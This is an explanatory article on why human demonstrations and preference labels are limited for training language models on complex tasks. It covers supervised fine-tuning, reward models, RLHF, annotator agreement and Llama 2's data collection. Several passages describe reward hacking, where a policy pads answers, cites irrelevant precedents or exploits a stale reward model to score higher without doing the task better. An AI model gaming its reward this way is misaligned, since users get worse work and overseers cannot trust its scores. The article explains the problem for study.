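# Limits of human demonstrations and preference labels for training AI on complex tasks

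## How human demonstrations and preferences train a language model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This alone does not make it follow instructions, so developers train it further, and much of this training has relied on two kinds of data from people. A demonstration is a response that a person writes for the model to imitate. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Both are fairly easy to supply when a good answer is short and most people would recognise it.

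Human demonstrations and preference labels are much harder to supply for intricate tasks, which have many steps or requirements and take expertise or a lot of time to do well or to judge. For example, two competent lawyers might each write a twenty-page memo on whether a company may end a supply contract early. One opens with the conclusion and discusses two precedents at length, while the other works through every clause and ends with a hedged conclusion. A third lawyer prefers the first memo because a client could act on it, and a fourth prefers the second because it mentions a risk that the first leaves out. None of the lawyers has made a mistake, but a model trained on their memos and preferences gets conflicting information about what makes a memo good. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a paper on using written principles in place of human labels, describes both consistent demonstrations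 and "in-distribution" preferences as hard to obtain for intricate tasks. In-distribution preferences are judgments of responses like those the model currently writes.

### The standard pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, treats this recipe as canonical. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, who are paid to write demonstrations and judge responses.

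Demonstrations come first. Annotators wrote responses to prompts, and supervised fine-tuning adjusted the model to make those responses more probable, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises

loss = −[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

where π is the policy: the model under training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Its main effect is on the form of the answer. The RLHF Book gives the example of a model without such training, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then runs on into the governor of Florida and a list of dates, as a web page might.

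This loss does not measure whether a demonstration is good. If half the lawyers put the conclusion first and half put it last, the policy that minimises the loss picks between the two at random, using each about half the time. The model also reproduces differences in the lawyers' thoroughness and accuracy in this way.

Preference labels avoid part of this problem because annotators no longer have to write anything. A core intuition behind the method, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 preference labels. Other developers show annotators two responses and ask how much better one is on a graded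 scale, though they often train only on which response won and discard the strength of the preference. The winner may also be incorrect, since one memo can be labeled better even when both are wrong about the contract.

People cannot judge every response that the next stage will generate, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output changed, so that it returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a response y⁺ beating a response y⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

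P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores predict an even contest. A gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scored response wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Only gaps carry meaning: adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

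loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is now the response that the annotator preferred. With a gap of 1, a label that matches the scores adds 0.31 to the loss and a label that contradicts them adds 1.31, so every contrary label pulls the two scores closer together. If 73 of 100 lawyers prefer memo A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. If they split evenly, it is lowest at a gap of zero, which is also the result for two memos so alike that nobody can tell them apart. A single score therefore cannot separate a pair that leaves everyone indifferent from a pair that divides the profession into two camps.

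*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the same ambiguity in everyday use, where one user wants a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their reward model captured the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

In the last stage the policy writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels attached. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the name for this procedure of training a policy against a reward model that learned from human preference labels. The policy should maximise

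E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here E is an average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself produces, π₀ is the fine-tuned model from which this stage starts, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. The policy receives the reward model's score minus a penalty for making a response much more probable than the starting model did. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 points. The best policy under this objective multiplies π₀(y | x) by the exponential of r(x, y)/β and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The smaller β is, the further the scores can move the policy from the starting model.

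The KL penalty is used because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Under enough optimisation, a policy can drift towards responses that score higher without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. For instance, if annotators tended to favour longer memos, the policy can gain reward by padding. The penalty limits this drift, but it depends only on distance from the starting model, so it restrains real improvements just as much as reward hacking.

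RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The RLHF Book lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer.

### New responses, new tasks and new judges

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores are most trustworthy on material that resembles them. Such material is called in-distribution, and material unlike the training examples is called out-of-distribution. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on one preference dataset and measure how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. They test it first on pairs held back from the same dataset, then on pairs from other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness.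 Those other datasets can differ in their prompts, response style and labelling rules all at once. It is useful to separate these differences because they require different remedies.

RLHF itself causes a shift in the responses that the reward model scores. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) uses the term "response shift" for cases where the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source, such as another model or an updated version of the same one. Suppose annotators compared clumsy early memos, and the worse memo was usually the one that rambled. After some training, the policy writes fluent memos that go wrong by misreading a precedent, but the reward model was trained on hardly any labels about that kind of fault.

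The usual remedy is on-policy data, meaning preference labels on responses sampled from the current policy. Developers can repeat the last two stages of Ouyang and colleagues' method indefinitely, collecting comparisons on the best policy so far, training a new reward model on them, and then training a new policy. According to Lambert, practitioners use "on-policy" a little loosely to cover data from the current family of models. Demonstrations do not go out of date in this way because supervised fine-tuning does not require comparisons between the model's own outputs.

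The task can also change, so that the prompts differ from those in the training data. For example, a reward model trained on contract memos may have to score tax opinions. Labeling more of the latest contract memos would help little, so the developer needs tax prompts and annotators who know tax law.

The judges can also change while the prompts and responses stay the same. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes a policy that learns from the preferences of one population and then serves users who want something else. For example, junior associates might label memos that a company's general counsel will later read. To check for this mismatch, Ouyang and colleagues had the finished models judged by a second group of annotators who had produced none of the training data. Even if the same annotators stay on, their standards can drift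 over months of work. New labels from the original annotators do not fix a mismatch between them and the eventual users, however closely the labelled responses match the current policy.

### Measuring how far annotators agree

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes among the most common measures for sorting items into categories, removes the matches that chance would produce:

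κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, and each picks the left-hand response half the time. Random labels would match on 50% of pairs, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46. If both picked the left-hand response 80% of the time, chance agreement would rise to 68%, and the same 73% would give a kappa of 0.16. For ratings on an ordered scale, weighted kappa treats close ratings as partial agreement, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 lowers it less than one between 1 and 5.

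Percentage agreement is easy to confuse with the win rate in the Bradley-Terry model. If each annotator independently has a 73% chance of preferring memo A to memo B, the chance that two of them agree, by both picking A or both picking B, is about 61% (0.73² + 0.27²).

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of annotators, for both categories and numerical ratings, and for incomplete data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers mark ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 marks are zeros, chance would produce disagreement on only about 44% of items. The observers disagree on 40%, only slightly less than that, so alpha is 0.095.

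Alpha can also fall below zero, which means that the annotators disagree more than chance would predict. If two lawyers each approve five of ten memos but never the same ones, because one rewards caveats and the other penalizes them, their alpha is −0.9. Krippendorff attributes negative values to such systematic disagreement or to sampling error, so a slightly negative value from a handful of items may be due to chance. When the disagreement is systematic, the average of the two ratings reflects neither lawyer's standard.

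For numerical ratings, researchers often report the intraclass correlation. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) define it broadly as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a set of graded memos, the variance of interest comes from real differences in quality between memos, and the rest comes from differences between graders and from random error. A value below 0.5 means that grader differences and random error account for more than half of the total variance.

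Different versions of the intraclass correlation can give quite different values for the same ratings. If one grader always marks a point lower than another, the gap lowers the versions that measure absolute agreement but does not affect those that measure consistency. Some versions describe the reliability of a single grader, and others describe that of the average of several graders. With purely random error, a value of 0.5 for one grader corresponds to 0.8 for the average of four. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used.

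James lists vague instructions, too little training and real subjectivity in the task as possible explanations for a low value on any of these measures. Only the first two have an obvious fix. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, since two lawyers who both overlook the same overruled precedent will agree about a memo that is wrong.

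## Inconsistent demonstrations in the training of Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, in 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but few developers have described their work with annotators as fully as Touvron, Martin and colleagues did in *Llama 2* (2023).

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public data. Third parties offered millions of demonstrations, but many were too poor or too alike to train a good chat model. Meta therefore paid vendors, which supply and manage annotators, for new demonstrations in which annotators wrote both the prompt and the response. Results improved notably when the team set aside the millions of third-party examples and used the much smaller set from its vendors.

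Meta's team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. By then it had noticed that data from different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to markedly different models. It had also compared 180 human demonstrations with the fine-tuned model's responses and was surprised to find that the model's responses were often competitive. This suggested that annotators' time would be better used on preference labels, and Meta went on to collect more than a million. Touvron and colleagues gave no figures for the differences between vendors and no win rate for the 180 examples. A win rate from a sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

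*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* argues that even proficient annotators differ significantly in how they write. According to the paper, the model learned this variety, including the "tail-end of poorly executed annotation", and the skill of the best writers capped its performance. The paper suggests that annotators vary less when they compare two responses than when they write one. In support, it plots the scores that its reward model gave to successive versions of Llama 2-Chat. The lowest-scoring responses gradually disappeared once RLHF began. This fits the explanation, but RLHF trained the model to score well on reward models of this kind, so some improvement in the scores was to be expected anyway.

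### Why imitation copies poor demonstrations

The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends only on how probable the policy makes the demonstrations. Suppose that one demonstration in ten is poor and that nothing in the prompts reveals which. If the policy writes poor responses a share q of the time, the part of the average loss that depends on q is

−0.9 log(1 − q) − 0.1 log q

The loss is lowest at q = 0.1, where it equals 0.33. It would be 0.47 for a policy that wrote poor responses 1% of the time, and 0.69 for one that wrote them 0.1% of the time. Training therefore pushes a policy that rarely writes poor responses back towards writing them 10% of the time.

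Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, place this result in the older field of imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's recorded actions. They treat each token as an action and the preceding text as the situation in which the model chooses it. Supervised fine-tuning is then behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation learning method, and it minimises a KL divergence averaged over the demonstrations. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything the annotators wrote, so the model has to cover everything in the data, good and bad.

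Researchers can also compute the KL divergence in the other direction, averaging over the policy's own responses. In the example above, a policy that never wrote a poor response would then have a penalty of only 0.11. Such a policy could write in one common way and never use the others. The calculation requires the probability that annotators would have written any given response, which nobody knows. Researchers can estimate it by training a second model to distinguish human responses from the policy's, but Sun and van der Schaar describe this kind of training as unstable and expensive.

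Meta's experience with its vendors contradicts the claim that demonstrations always have higher quality and less noise than preference labels, at least for demonstrations that a developer buys in bulk. Some people favour demonstrations partly because of that claim.

The one-in-ten result applies only when the policy samples responses with exactly the probabilities it learned. Developers often sample at a lower temperature, which favours tokens that are already probable. This can suppress rare blunders, but not a bad habit that most annotators share.

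The skill of the best writers is also not a strict cap. If ten lawyers each make different small mistakes, the most common choice at every point in a memo may be correct, and a policy that always makes the most common choice could outperform all ten. A policy can also outperform its annotators if it learns from automatic checks instead of examples, as the Chinese company DeepSeek later showed. But imitation does not train the policy to look for an approach that none of the annotators used.

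### How mistakes add up over a long task

A small share of bad steps does much more harm in complex tasks. If any mistake ruins the result, a policy that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). At 99% per step it succeeds about 60% of the time, and it needs 99.8% per step to succeed 90% of the time.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the policy never corrects one. In practice, a policy may correct some of its mistakes, but a mistake may also make further mistakes more likely. If a model misreads a clause on page two of a memo, it writes the next eighteen pages based on that misreading, and the demonstrations contain few examples of what to do next because competent lawyers seldom misread the clause.

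Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the learner departs from the expert's action in a situation that the expert would reach. Then

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The bound grows with T² because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can take it into unfamiliar situations where it may get every remaining step wrong. With ε at 0.001, the bound allows up to 2.5 extra mistakes in a task of 50 steps and 250 in a task of 500. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected numbers would be 0.05 and 0.5.

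Some tasks reach this worst-case bound, but in many others mistakes do less harm. Ross and colleagues also consider a learner whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself. If the expert could recover from any single wrong step at an extra cost of at most u, the learner's extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the task's length T as long as u stays small.

Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), aims to produce such a learner:

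1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy attempt the task and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps from a human driver, because the laps were very similar and contained no examples of recovering from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further away and never showed what to do right next to one.

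In a third test, which was closer to writing, the policy read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong guess affected only a small part of the input for the next letter, so there were fewer compounding errors to prevent. Errors in a long memo probably accumulate more than in the handwriting test, since one bad paragraph can cause mistakes in later ones, but less than in the kart test, since the model can still reread the contract.

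DAgger resembles collecting on-policy data for reward models, but it requires more work from the expert. For legal memos, a lawyer would have to read a half-finished draft containing errors, work out the model's approach, and write the next step. The lawyer would have to repeat this for each new version of the policy.

More recent theory is more favourable to plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning uses. They assumed that the same policy applies at every step and that the learner is flexible enough to match the expert exactly. They proved that if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does,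 brings no general improvement in that setting. Their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with the proof, since longer episodes did not make imitation worse once they had put the rewards on a common scale. The results of simplified tests on text generation were mostly consistent with it too.

The result changes for an expert whose actions vary at random. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long can need four times as many, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Llama 2's annotators, taken together, were such an expert, because nobody could have predicted from a prompt whether a careful or a careless writer would answer it. Inconsistent writing can therefore do harm beyond adding some poor responses to the training data, because it also removes a guarantee that imitation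 will work on long tasks.

### One skilled operator against six mixed ones

Meta did not publish a comparison of models trained on one annotator's demonstrations and on many annotators' demonstrations, but roboticists have run a similar experiment. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), people remotely controlled robot arms to do tasks of varying difficulty. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each task. Six others (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) gave 50 each for most of the tasks.

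In the Square task, a simulated arm picks up a square nut and fits it onto a rod. The table gives success rates for policies trained on different sets of these demonstrations. Plain imitation chooses each movement from the current situation alone, while the version with history also uses what came before. Each figure averages the best result from each of three training runs.

| Source of demonstrations | Number | Plain imitation | Imitation with history |
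|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| The two best of the six | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The two best and the two worst | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| The two worst | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |

Plain imitation did 26 percentage points worse with the six operators than with the one, despite having 100 more demonstrations. Adding the two worst operators' demonstrations to those of the two best also lowered its success rate. When imitation used history, the gap between one operator and six shrank to six points, and the worst operators' demonstrations helped.

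Llama 2 resembles the version with history, because a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it. Once it has written a page in the style of the lawyer who puts the conclusion first, it can continue in that style without drifting into the other lawyer's. Varied demonstrations may therefore harm a language model less than the figures for plain imitation suggest. But even with history, the robot did worse when trained on varied demonstrations. It succeeded 84.0% of the time after training on 200 demonstrations from the one experienced operator, compared with 73.3% after training on the same number from the best and worst operators combined.

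Mandlekar and colleagues think the six operators' data did worse because it contained both poorer work and a wider range of strategies. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, since no group consisted of equally skilled people using different methods. This matters to a developer hiring lawyers, because better recruitment would fix poor work, but two excellent lawyers can still write memos in incompatible ways.

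### Whether a small, uniform set is enough

If inconsistency is the problem, a developer could collect far fewer demonstrations and make sure they are consistent. The best-known argument for this approach is *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples with responses in a consistent style and obtained a capable chatbot. *LIMA* argues that a model learns almost everything it knows before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what form its answers should take.

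Touvron and colleagues considered their findings similar in spirit, though their set was more than 27 times larger. They also had some success with a small set for a narrower purpose. After training on 1,000 demonstrations that concerned particular dates, Llama 2-Chat appeared to take account of the date of a question in a few dozen manual checks. The model already had information about when things had happened and only needed training to use it.

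This reply is weaker for complex tasks. A thousand examples could easily teach a model to open a memo with its conclusion, but they would be much less likely to teach it which of two conflicting precedents controls a contract if it could not already work that out. Zhou and colleagues tested mostly single replies to chat prompts, so their results do not show whether the same holds for long tasks.

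The limited evidence on harder tasks suggests that they need more demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues retrained their history-based policies on smaller sets. With a fifth of the demonstrations, the policies still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on the two easiest tasks, but on the harder ones they did substantially worse even with half. Those robots had no equivalent of a language model's pretraining, so the comparison is loose. Foster and colleagues also prove that the number of demonstrations needed rises with the length of the task, at least when every step can add to the total penalty. Today's base models can do far more before fine-tuning than those of 2023, so a small set should be enough for a wider range of tasks.

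Uniformity also has a risk. If one lawyer writes or edits all 1,000 memos, the model learns that lawyer's blind spots along with a consistent style, and the data contains no other lawyer's judgment to offset them.

### Recording people at their computers

Developers have recently returned to human demonstrations on a large scale to train computer-use agents, which are models that operate software by clicking and typing. Web text contains many instructions for using a spreadsheet but few click-by-click records of someone using one. *OpenCUA* (2025) introduced a tool that runs in the background on annotators' own computers and records screen video, mouse and keyboard input, and a structured description of what is on the screen. Annotators review and edit the recording before submitting it.

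Clean recordings are still hard to get. During data collection for *MolmoWeb* (2026), a browser extension sometimes failed to take a screenshot. Annotators had to wait after every action for the page to load and the screenshot to appear, and the tool displayed a warning if they went too fast. As a result, the recorded browsing is slightly artificial.

For *AgentHorizon* (2026), Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues commissioned 850 recordings from professional annotators to test how well AI models judge whether someone has completed a task. According to the vendor, each task took an average of 4 hours to design and record, and reviews raised the total to 7.15 hours. The recordings last about 12 minutes each, so an hour of recording required about 37 hours of paid work. The whole project took 6,077.5 hours, about three times the original estimate. A training set might take less work, since these annotators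 also had to devise pairs of tasks that differed in one crucial detail.

After all that work, Lù and colleagues still dropped 327 of the 850 recordings (38%) as examples of a correctly completed task, because reviewers had concerns they could not resolve. The work came to 11.6 hours for each of the 523 recordings that remained. Some of the dropped recordings may have been fine, and the share that was wrong is unknown because the team did not measure agreement between independent annotators. But professionals made these recordings, following instructions that annotators had written for the purpose, and a developer who skipped the reviews would have trained on all 850.

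Length probably explains part of this. The median task had 121 steps, and a person who gets 99% of steps right and corrects no mistakes would complete only about 30% of such tasks without an error. AI models could take over some of the reviewing, but on the harder tasks even the best AI judge, GPT-5.5, rejected 28% of the valid recordings and accepted 10% of those that did not match their instructions.

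Agents can generate their own recordings far more cheaply than people can. According to *UI-Mate* (2026), however, these recordings are biased towards tasks that current agents can already do, so the project adds human recordings to cover real work and rarer situations. The human recordings contain a person's actions but not the reasoning that the policy is supposed to write before each action. The UI-Mate team generates this reasoning afterwards while keeping the actions fixed, so a policy trained on the data imitates the person's actions and a reconstruction of their reasoning.

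Demonstrations of software also go out of date when the software changes. *GUIDE* (2026) cites this in favor of its own method, which automatically extracts guidance from tutorial videos on the web. When a menu is redesigned, a developer who relies on manual recordings may have to collect new ones, and each costs much more than processing a video automatically.

In April 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that Meta was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta's models needed "real examples" of how people use computers, according to a statement quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). Such recordings take almost no extra working time, but they would worsen the problem of inconsistent demonstrations that Meta had with Llama 2. An ordinary working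 day includes wrong turns, personal shortcuts and abandoned tasks, and a model trained to imitate recordings that haven't been carefully filtered will learn those as well.

Meta paused its employee mouse-tracking programme in June after a lapse exposed sensitive data, according to Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). By mid-September the company had suspended the programme, after workers protested and the collected data leaked internally, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

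## Preference labels that went out of date in the training of Llama 2

After Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2, it switched its annotators to preference labels, and they produced 1,418,091 in 14 weekly batches. For each label, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose one. The annotator then rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The two responses came from different variants of the model at different temperatures, which made them less alike. Meta collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each.

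Meta collected preference labels for Llama 2 in stages, rather than all before RLHF began, because the chat model kept changing. As labels came in, the team trained better reward models and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Each version's responses differed from those of the version before. According to Touvron and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't trained on these new responses, so before each new round of tuning, annotators compared responses from the latest version.

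The old labels were as accurate as before, so Meta kept them and added new ones. It also kept public preference datasets, which mostly compare the outputs of other models, and saw no harm from them.

Training only on the newest responses made one version of Llama 2, RLHF-V3, worse at composing rhyming poems. Up to RLHF-V4, Meta relied on rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the model trains on it. RLHF-V3 trained only on responses that RLHF-V2 had written. Meta fixed the problem by adding back the best responses from all earlier versions.

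Meta also checked for reward hacking by scoring responses with a second, more general reward model trained on public data. The two reward models did not diverge, and Touvron and colleagues suggest that the regular updates may have helped. Confirming this would require a parallel run without fresh labels. They also cite earlier research on the danger of stale labels rather than testing it themselves.

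### Answers longer than any that people had judged

An invented example shows how a reward model can go wrong on unfamiliar responses. Suppose annotators compare answers of 100 to 300 words, and the longer answer is usually better because the short ones leave things out. The reward model learns to add 0.5 to the score for each extra 100 words. It therefore scores a 300-word answer 1 point higher than a 100-word answer, which means it predicts that annotators will prefer the longer one 73% of the time. If that matches the labels, the reward model will also do well on held-out labels from the same batch.

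The policy then tries an answer of 1,500 words. Compared with a 300-word answer, its lead is

(1,500 − 300)/100 × 0.5 = 6

and σ(6) is 0.998. The reward model predicts that the 1,500-word answer wins 99.8% of the time, although no annotator has ever judged an answer of that length.

The KL penalty would not necessarily prevent this. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies an answer's probability, relative to that of a shorter one, by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, for every extra 100 words. The trained policy would still favor short answers only if the starting policy almost never wrote long ones.

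A few new labels could correct the error quickly. If an annotator prefers the 300-word answer to the 1,500-word one, that label adds 6.0 to the Bradley-Terry loss, about 19 times as much as a label that matches the reward model's ranking when the two scores differ by 1. But annotators can only give such a label once the policy has started to write long answers, so a developer who stopped collecting labels earlier would never get it.

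Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to illustrate the same failure, and report that in other experiments their policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A developer could penalise length directly, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tried such a correction and found that it did not relieve the broader problem and might make it worse. Other flaws are harder to spot than length. In a legal memo, for example, the reward model might have learned to reward citations, and the policy might start to cite precedents that have nothing to do with the contract.

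### Better responses that were harder to tell apart

Fresh labels kept the reward model's training data up to date with the chat model's latest responses, but the labels became less informative. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attributed this to the chat model's improvement, since annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses.

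The table shows how often each of Meta's reward models gave the higher score to the response the annotator preferred. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Reward model and test labels | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

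A reward model can score 54.7% without being bad. If 55% of annotators would choose response A and 45% response B, even a perfect reward model would match only 55% of the labels. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators also agreed with each other less when the two responses were similar. In Meta's final evaluations, where three people judged every comparison, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the two models had similar win rates.

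Pairs of nearly equal responses take many labels to learn from. If 80% of annotators prefer response A, about 20 labels on that pair give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If 55% prefer A, the same chance takes about 780 labels. A reward model can pool evidence from many pairs, so it doesn't need 780 labels on each one, but the individual labels are just as noisy.

Meta's weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, a factor of 45, because it added more annotators and they became faster. Accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended. The batch figures don't show how much of that growth a developer would need just to offset the weaker labels.

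Meta also made use of the strength of each preference, which many developers discard. It subtracted a margin m from the gap between the two scores before computing the loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

The margin was large for "significantly better" and zero for "negligibly better", so the reward model had to score clear winners further above the responses they beat. Adding the larger of two sets of margins raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but lowered it on near-equal pairs from 54.5% to 54.3%. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear pairs matter most for improving the model. That is reasonable early in training, because confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm, but later most of the remaining improvements may be small.

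Meta also asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move towards complex ones, so the later batches differ from the earlier ones in the complexity of the prompts as well as the quality of the model. On a complex task, an annotator may rate two responses as nearly equal because both are excellent, or because judging them properly would take hours. The ratings do not distinguish these cases. If annotators often rate responses as nearly equal because they are hard to judge, the better model is not the only reason for the weak labels, and more time or expertise per label would help.

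### What happens when the labels stop

The cleanest test of when to collect labels comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which predates chatbots trained with RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using a reward model that learned from comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, with clips of the program's current behavior, but in one variant they collected them all at the beginning.

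The two versions used the same number of labels, generally 700 for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. A computer generated the labels from the true score, so human error cannot explain the difference either. Training on early labels alone worked poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a program that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

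In their own schedule, the rate of labeling fell in inverse proportion to the training time so far, so each doubling of training time used about the same number of labels. If the second million steps needed 500 labels, the next 500 would cover two million steps and the 500 after that would cover four million. The timing still mattered. When one contractor departed from the usual schedule on a robot task, the program's progress became irregular.

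Stale labels probably harm a language model less than they harmed the program that learned Pong. The Atari programs began by acting at random, so the first clips contained hardly any competent play. Llama 2-Chat could already write decent responses before anyone compared them, and its later responses resembled its earlier ones more than the Atari programs' later play resembled their early play.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers kept 10% of these for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the smaller models without collecting more labels, and compared the smaller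 models' scores with the gold model's as training went on.

The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose and then fell, a pattern that Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy, so it measures how far the policy has moved. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, and it reaches zero at

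d* = e^(a/b − 1)

At this peak the score is b × d*. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak.

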